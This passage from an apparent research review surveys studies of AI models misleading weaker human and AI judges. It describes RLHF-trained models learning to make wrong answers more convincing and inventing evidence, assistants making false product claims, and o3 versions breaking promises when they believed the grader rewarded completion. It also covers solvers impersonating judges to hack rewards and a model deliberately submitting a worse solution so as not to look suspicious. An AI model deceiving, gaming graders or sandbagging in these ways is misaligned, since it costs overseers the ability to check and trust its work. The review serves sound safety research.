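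Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model reduced the gain from adding a critic from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better without a critic, so the critic had less to add. The gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, and simplifying them reduced it to 7.3 points for the original judge. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

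A model's advantage over the judge can therefore make its errors easier to detect, provided that a critic shares the advantage and can use it to produce evidence the judge can check. In these tasks, the critic could offer an input that made a program fail, and the judge could work through it. A claim about an obscure court decision is harder to check that way. Elasky and colleagues did not test factual questions, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

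The judge may also need a minimum level of ability before debate helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe their result in *When does debate help a weak judge?* as a threshold of this kind. The results for Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge fit this pattern, as do those for the small Gemma model that debate misled in Carro and colleagues' experiment. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that weaker AI judges ended up more deeply fooled by the models trained against them, but could not separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of the gap between the models.

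### Trusting an apparent expert

Judges that summarize a critic's opinion instead of testing it may also be swayed by who seems to hold the opinion. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions on mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added one sentence saying, without giving a reason, that a certain person thought a particular answer was correct. The person's stated expertise varied, in medicine from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

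Wrong endorsements generally lowered accuracy more when they came from more senior people. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement, 52% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, and 19% when a physician did. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident, even though most of its answers were now wrong.

The physician's title gave the model no information about the question beyond which answer to choose. An AI judge could therefore accept a false claim because its source appears knowledgeable, whether or not the source is. Still, deferring to a physician is often sensible, and the same model's accuracy rose to 92% when the endorsement was correct.

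All of the models were fairly small, and Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without letting it write out any reasoning. A judge that could reason through the question first might resist the effect better. The researchers could also reduce the effect by altering the models' internal activity. They found the adjustment by comparing answers written in the style of a professor with answers written in the style of a high-school student, none of which mentioned a title. An answer that sounds like an expert's may therefore affect these models in partly the same way as one labeled as an expert's.

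## Training experiments: what models learn from fallible judges

If developers train a model on the verdicts of a judge that trusts expert-sounding answers, the model can learn to sound like an expert whether or not it is right. Human judges pose this risk too, since developers commonly train chat models on human approval.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

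This process rewards answers that look correct to a rater. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 65% of polished wrong ones and 40% of clumsy wrong ones. A model does best by giving the right answer when it can find it, but when it can't, it can still raise its approval rate from 40% to 65% by polishing its wrong answers, without learning anything about the subject.

### Training that misled readers and programmers

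In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two models with about 7 billion parameters each, small by current standards. One model answered two-choice questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming problems, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose two because programmers in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. To count as correct, a program had to pass all the tests for its problem, about 34 on average.

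People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments and had screened out applicants who agreed blindly with the model or checked carelessly.

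| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

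People approved more of the output after training, but the models were barely more accurate, if at all. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points in the first reading experiment and 18.3 points in programming.

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in the questions. In several earlier experiments, a better model's errors may have been hard to spot because it got only the hard questions wrong. People didn't put in less effort either. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

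Training made the reading model's arguments for wrong answers more convincing. Before training, it sometimes switched sides partway through an argument. Afterwards, it argued consistently for one side, and its logical mistakes were subtler. It invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more believable. One reader who saw made-up economic figures wrote, "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The model also quoted real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a reader could confirm that a quotation was genuine and still be misled.

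The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer of the obvious slips that people look for. Programmers who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

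The researchers also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their false positive rates rose much less. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seem to have caused most of the problem.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that researchers at Anthropic had trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. One possible reason for the difference is that the Anthropic model had learned to switch between good and bad code, whereas the RLHF model always wrote code to pass simple tests. The RLHF model may therefore have had no internal signal that marked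 its wrong programs as wrong.

These results suggest that a model's errors can become harder to detect without the model getting better at the task. Training made the model better at satisfying a particular kind of checker, and the rewards gave it almost no new information about the stories or the programming problems.

### Doubts about the experiment

Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a story of roughly 4,000 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They might have caught more errors with more time. Wen and colleagues did not test this or compare evaluators of different ability, but the time limit was the same before and after training, so it alone can't explain the increase.

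Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that training had cut each story off after about a tenth of its length. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models were not given the story. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it.

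When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. They also found that roughly a third of the programming problems were missing part of their description. Programs could be at most 384 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which may have encouraged dense code.

They then fixed the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

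Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique. They pointed out that common training software also cuts long texts and that real raters don't have time to check long documents. They said they had meant the rewards to be flawed but had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. The critics accept that training on approval can encourage deception but think the effect is smaller than it appeared in the experiment. They fixed only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

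Given this critique, the experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, since a careful developer would let the model read the whole story. The false positive rates still stand, because people who had the full story did accept those wrong answers. If anything, the critique strengthens the case that a model doesn't need superior knowledge to mislead, since this model saw much less of each story during training than the people who later judged its answers.

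The repaired experiment also suggests that knowledge can steer training toward the truth, provided the reward model has it too. But Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, so they did not test what a well-informed model learns from a poorly informed judge, which is the situation that worries safety researchers.

### A shopping assistant that knows more than its users

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a situation closer to this. They tested shopping assistants based on small Llama models, before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction. The assistant could see a table of product features, but users could see only the prices. The researchers varied the table's entry for whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted.

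| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate its beliefs. Training had changed the model's claims much more than these estimated beliefs. In this report's terms, the model had become less honest but not much less accurate.

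The assistant could mislead without having the correct information. It made false or unfounded claims more often when the table had no information about the feature than when the table showed the feature was missing. Evidence that a claim was false seems to have made the model slightly less likely to make it, though it still did so about two-thirds of the time.

Knowledge may have mattered more when the assistant misled users through selective disclosure. After training, the assistant used this tactic more often, and the loss to users associated with each use nearly doubled, while the loss associated with unsupported claims hardly changed. These results depend on another AI model to identify the tactics. That model usually matched the majority of people given the same task, but those people often disagreed with one another.

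The shopping models came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (2025), which also tested a remedy. Evaluators rated the assistant after seeing a simulation of what happened later, such as a shopper learning that a new television lacked the promised resolution. Training on these ratings made the assistant more useful than training on immediate ones, and users remained satisfied. The method gives overseers information they lacked during the original conversation, so it can't help with errors that nobody discovers.

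### Siding with the grader

A model can learn misleading habits without any idea of who is judging it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also learn to act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their output. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. None had received safety training.

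A model that tries to please its grader behaves like one that follows its developers' wishes, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each side wanted, so the copies had no examples of behavior to imitate.

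The copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool. They could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, but less honest under the other belief. An overseer who tested it only in the first case would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

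Both versions had learned from the same documents, so the difference probably reflects how they used the information more than how much they had. Across 14 programming evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew, while responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users wanting one coding style and OpenAI's leaders another, changed little. If the late version had simply absorbed the documents better, those responses should also have become stronger.

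The researchers also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests used to score their code. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

The main result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The researchers also needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed the models' behavior, so if another model showed no effect, the choice of documents might be the reason. They did not ask anyone to spot the broken promises, so the study can't show whether those were harder to detect.

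Deliberate deception requires knowledge of the overseer as well as of the subject. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Training with a critic and a weaker judge

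Debate could make these tactics less rewarding, because an opponent can point them out during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is assigned, and RLAIF is a version of RLHF in which an AI judge replaces the human raters.

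In one experiment, researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of readings in which the judge accepted the answer. In the debate version, the model being trained also wrote a short critique of each solution before the judge decided, and the critic gained whatever the solver lost.

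Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The critic made a larger difference after the peak. Without it, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With it, accuracy and the judge's performance held up for much longer.

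The solver's tricks had little to do with mathematics. Without a critic, it began adding comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A person would probably have noticed the impersonation immediately, so these results don't show that people would have struggled to detect the solver's errors.

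Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also found that gains in reward carried over to new problems better when the model trained against the judge than when it trained on correct answers. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If that is right, a model could learn tricks for exploiting a judge on one subject and use them on another it knows little about.

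When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before answering and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the solver learned to exploit it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic slowed this and restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. However, the critic often invented quotations during the debates, and both sides resorted to capital letters and bold text.

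The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

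In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. A critic's knowledge may therefore do little to help an overseer who can't recognize a good objection.

Slower training may explain some of debate's advantage. In the debate version, the researchers made each model update a quarter as large and devoted only half of the training to writing solutions, so the solver had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Slower training wouldn't readily explain the higher peak accuracy, but that gain was only about two points. The problems also had definite answers, and the judge was closely related to the model it judged. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect that judges will find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones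 on subjects where answers can't be checked.

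## Persuasion and fluency experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes language models persuasive on political issues, many of which have no single correct answer. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 issues. The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with facts, or with statements that looked like facts.

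Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the original change in their opinions remained.

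### Facts as a means of persuasion

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction, which was simply to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 points. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than any other. Appealing to the participant's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction, as did drawing out the participant's views at length before arguing. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

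Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density by having GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769. Its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. In a broader analysis, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion that the experimental conditions produced.

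The link is less precise than these figures suggest. The correlation between information density and persuasion across the instructions was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match, but the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims the model made. An instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or the length of its replies, and those changes could account for some of the effect.

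A second model with web access then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings also agreed well with the fact-checkers'. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims did so overall. The share was lower when they told the most persuasive models to concentrate on facts.

| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts |
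|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy, but by less. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, with a reward model choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. With open models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

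In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models made an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. This works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the first group, compared with about one overall.

A model can make many claims without knowing much. Choosing the best reply raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, though the researchers assumed the two were the same size, and its claims were 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

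Knowledge may still have contributed. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, opinion change rose by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to build the model. The larger models also made more accurate claims, but they probably argued better too, so knowledge may explain only part of the gain.

### Whether false claims persuade

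False claims were more common in the most persuasive conversations. They might have been the reason those conversations worked, or a by-product of packing in more claims of every kind. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while another stays fixed. They used the averages for each experimental condition in an equation of this form:

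Change in opinion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

Suppose conversations in two conditions contain 20 claims each, but 4 are false in the first condition and 8 in the second. The equation predicts that the second will change opinions by 4 × c more than the first. If false claims are more persuasive than true ones, c should be positive. The researchers did not find a reliably positive c in any of the three experiments, which favors the by-product explanation.

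Because the total number of claims is held fixed, c compares each false claim with a true claim that could have taken its place. If c is zero, a false claim persuades as well as a true one. People ignore false claims altogether only if c equals −b. Failing to find a positive c is compatible with both, so it doesn't show that participants saw through the false claims.

The researchers also told one large Llama model to use made-up information. This did not make the model more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

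Nobody asked the participants to identify the false claims, so these experiments provide no false positive rate. A person can also reasonably change their mind about transport policy after hearing 20 claims, 16 of them true. Topics where one side is almost certainly wrong provide stronger evidence about whether people are being misled.

### Correcting and spreading conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI model could lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the change lasted. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions of the experiment, which found that facts and evidence were key to the effect. The model's arguments also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so people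 did not need to believe that the facts came from an AI, although experts also have a reputation for knowledge.

A model can learn decades of published rebuttals to conspiracy theories about events such as the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested whether a model could change people's minds about events so recent that there was almost nothing to learn. They ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 and 1,042 American adults respectively, all held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked to a model that tried to change their minds, some read a list of the known facts, and others talked to a model about something unrelated.

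The debunking conversation lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in each experiment, compared with the unrelated conversation. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 points in the experiment after the Trump shooting and 6.5 points in the one after Kirk's death.

The public knew little about the Trump gunman beyond what was on the list, so the model's advantage probably didn't come from knowing more about the event. The model relied less on evidence and logic than it did in conversations about older theories, and more on stressing how much was still unknown, asking people what would change their minds, and pointing them to credible sources. Facts may be the most effective way to persuade people when they are available, but the model could still persuade people with few of them.

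In these experiments, the model was trying to make people's beliefs more accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could also make them less accurate. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model was then told to argue for or against the theory, and was allowed to lie. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

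| Model | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 points | +11.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 points | +4.6 points | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, and 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

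In the first experiment, people said they learned more when the model argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, and they rated its arguments as slightly stronger. They did not think the model was more biased when it was misleading them. Arguments against the theories had an advantage only in producing the largest changes of mind. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

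GPT-4o had the same knowledge whichever side it argued, so these results show that a knowledgeable model can mislead people, but not that it needs its knowledge to do so. The third row of the table shows that telling the model to be accurate reduced its power to mislead by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed its power to correct false beliefs. To follow that instruction, the model had to know reasonably well which of its claims were true. Knowledge seems to have been more useful to the honest side, as in the debate about supersonic flight.

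This seems to conflict with the political experiments, where false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. The type of topic may explain the difference. Either side of a debate about taxation can cite plenty of true facts, so inventing more adds little. Few true facts support a false conspiracy theory, so a model that can't make up others soon has nothing left to cite. The instruction to be accurate may also have made GPT-4o argue less forcefully, which would have made it less persuasive even with equally good facts.

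Even the model that was supposed to be accurate raised belief by 4.6 points. Only a few of its claims were false, so selective disclosure may explain part of the effect.

The misled participants were easy to correct. After the first experiment, the researchers told them about the deception and had the model rebut its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants may have recognised better evidence, but they may also have deferred to the model a second time.

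### Wrong answers to questions about films

The models in these experiments had several minutes to make a case. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people will also accept a brief wrong answer with almost no supporting argument. In its five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer.

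The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be unlikely to have learned them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. In the first experiment, participants could send the model each question. In the later experiments, participants saw wrong answers the model had given earlier, and in the last one these appeared whether or not participants asked for them.

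In some conditions, people earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing.

| Experiment | Said "I don't know": without AI, with AI | Answered correctly: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36%, 6% | – |
| 1b (repeat of 1a) | 44%, 3% | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2, paid | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
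| 3, paid | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4 (advice always shown), unpaid | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4 (advice always shown), paid | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Across the unpaid conditions, accuracy fell from 27% without AI to 9% with it. In Experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it.

The AI's wrong answers led participants to get about 18 fewer questions right per 100 than people without it. If participants had used the AI only for questions they could not answer, the two groups would have got the same number right. Some of the lost correct answers would have been lucky guesses, since a question about the color of a uniform, for example, has only a few likely answers. But many people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out.

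Payment helped a little. In Experiments 2 and 3, paid participants asked for advice less often, and in Experiment 4, where they could not avoid seeing the advice, they overruled it more often. They were still much less accurate than people without AI. The figures for Experiment 2 imply that paid participants with AI lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 8 cents. Anyone who had declined every question would have lost nothing. These are small sums, and people might be more careful if they would lose their job over a mistake.

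Step 3.5 Flash did not know the answers, so its knowledge of the films cannot explain why people believed it. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer made people feel they knew enough to respond. Alternatively, people may have found chatbots reliable on other subjects and assumed that this one would know about films too. In that case, broad knowledge would matter indirectly, by giving AI models a reputation for reliability that makes people more likely to believe their mistakes. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

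A model that knew more would have given fewer wrong answers. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right, but all three failed on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually right.

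### Following right and wrong advice

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania tested how often people follow a chatbot's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. According to Tangermann, in *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, participants answered questions that tested reasoning and knowledge, and could consult the chatbot. In the experiment with the clearest results, which had 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

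The second figure is a false positive rate. People accepted right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference was too small to be much use. If half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, 54% of the answers people accepted would be right, compared with 50% if they accepted every answer.

Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right, so its mistakes did not depend on what it knew. Some questions required reasoning more than specialist knowledge, and participants could in principle have worked out the answers without help. Marcoccia and colleagues, describing the same research, add that people who consulted a chatbot that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident. Neither payment nor time pressure removed this effect.

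Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender". It resembles the deference of the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers, but those freelancers struggled to understand surgery or the law of evidence. Cognitive surrender can occur even when a person could check the answer but chooses not to.

### An assistant that lied about videos

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people in the United States and Britain to answer questions about short news and history videos on topics such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Checking was even easier in this experiment, because every answer was in one of three videos on the participant's screen. Some participants could also ask an assistant based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos.

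The experiment had three rounds of three questions. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third. The researchers recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. The table shows accuracy for the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes. Some of its figures are calculated from the differences that Møller and colleagues report.

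| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | about 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | about 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | about 81% | about 17% |

The deceptive assistant did little to lower the accuracy of people who had watched the relevant part. Among people who had not watched it, those with the assistant did much worse than those without one, so the assistant must have talked some of them out of answers they would otherwise have got right. People in every group rated their confidence at around 4.5 out of 5, so the assistant hardly affected it.

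The model's knowledge gave it no lasting advantage here, because participants could learn the same information by watching the videos. But when the assistant was deceiving them about the longer videos, they answered 60% of the questions without watching the relevant part. Even for videos of less than a minute, the figure was 45%.

Some people did become suspicious. With the short videos, after asking the assistant, people checked 7.9% of answers against the video when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive, possibly because some of the false answers sounded implausible. A more skilful liar might have prompted fewer checks.

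The helpful rounds may have mattered, because over the three rounds people relied on the assistant more and watched it less, and by the last round they had seen it answer six questions correctly. A model needs information to build such a record. Broad knowledge could therefore make later deception harder to detect by leading overseers to trust the model and stop checking, even if the lies require no special knowledge. Møller and colleagues say their results reflect trust built up in the earlier rounds, but they had no group whose assistant lied from the beginning, so they can't say how much of the effect came from that trust.

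### Conversational style, confidence and sources

If people often accept answers without checking them, presentation could affect which answers they accept. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with chatbots that differed in how conversational they were. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people put more trust in the more conversational chatbots, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a reply in conversation seems tailored to the person's question. Giving people a way to verify the information made them more sceptical.

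*Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025) found something similar with customer-service chatbots. Users were less satisfied when a chatbot made things up, but the drop was smaller if the chatbot seemed human. Satisfied users may not have believed the chatbot, however, since a customer can notice an error and forgive it.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that sometimes made up its answers. People were less likely to be misled when the chatbot was polite. This result and the one on conversational style can both be right, because politeness and conversational style differ. Together they suggest that an overseer can't treat friendliness as a single risk factor, and that developers would have to test each change of style separately.

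Style can also include explicit signs of reliability. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026), 5,151 people judged AI answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Showing how confident the model was, or where its information came from, changed how accurate people thought the answers were. The effect disappeared once people learned whether an answer was right. Overseers rarely find that out, so in ordinary use their first impression may persist.

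In a survey and interviews for the same project, people disagreed about what a model's confidence meant. They considered sources crucial but worried about how reliable the sources were and how much work checking them would take. They were sceptical of medical answers whatever signs of reliability appeared beside them, which suggests that people are more careful with some subjects than others.

### What the reader already knows

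A reader's own knowledge should offer some protection against false claims. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper. Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. Illingworth, who had written the paper, knew this was false. The paper analyzed poems about environmental change from community workshops and had nothing to do with memory.

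The 27% figure made the error more convincing. Illingworth calls it "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked", and says that if the paper had been someone else's, the summary alone would not have revealed the error. A model can easily invent a precise figure, but a reader may assume that it has a source. This is one anecdote, about an author who knew exactly what the paper contained. A specialist in the same field who had not read the paper might have accepted the figure.

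The video experiment had a similar result with many more people. Deception did far less damage to those who had watched the relevant part of the video. This difference probably overstates how much watching protected people, because participants chose what to watch. Those who watched may have been more careful people who would have caught more of the lies anyway. Some may also have started watching because an answer looked wrong. To measure how much the information itself helped, researchers would have to choose at random who saw it.

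People who had watched the video knew the specific fact in question, but general familiarity with a subject may help less. Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers for both widely seen and obscure films.

Knowing the right answer protects people only if they trust their own memory over the model's answer, and the film experiments suggest that many do not. Someone who vaguely remembers a red uniform but reads a confident statement that it was blue may think it sensible to believe the model, because it is so often right on other subjects. An expert who is certain of a fact does not have to make that choice. Researchers could test this by recording people's answers and confidence before showing them the model's answer, then counting how often they abandon a correct answer at each level of confidence.

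## Comparing models that know more with models that know less

A model's knowledge is harder to vary in an experiment than a reader's knowledge. Researchers can compare existing models, which also differ in size, training and style, or they can keep a subject out of a model's training text and see what changes. Most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

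Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They gave the models addition problems, anagrams, questions on geography and science, and tasks such as reformatting a list. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

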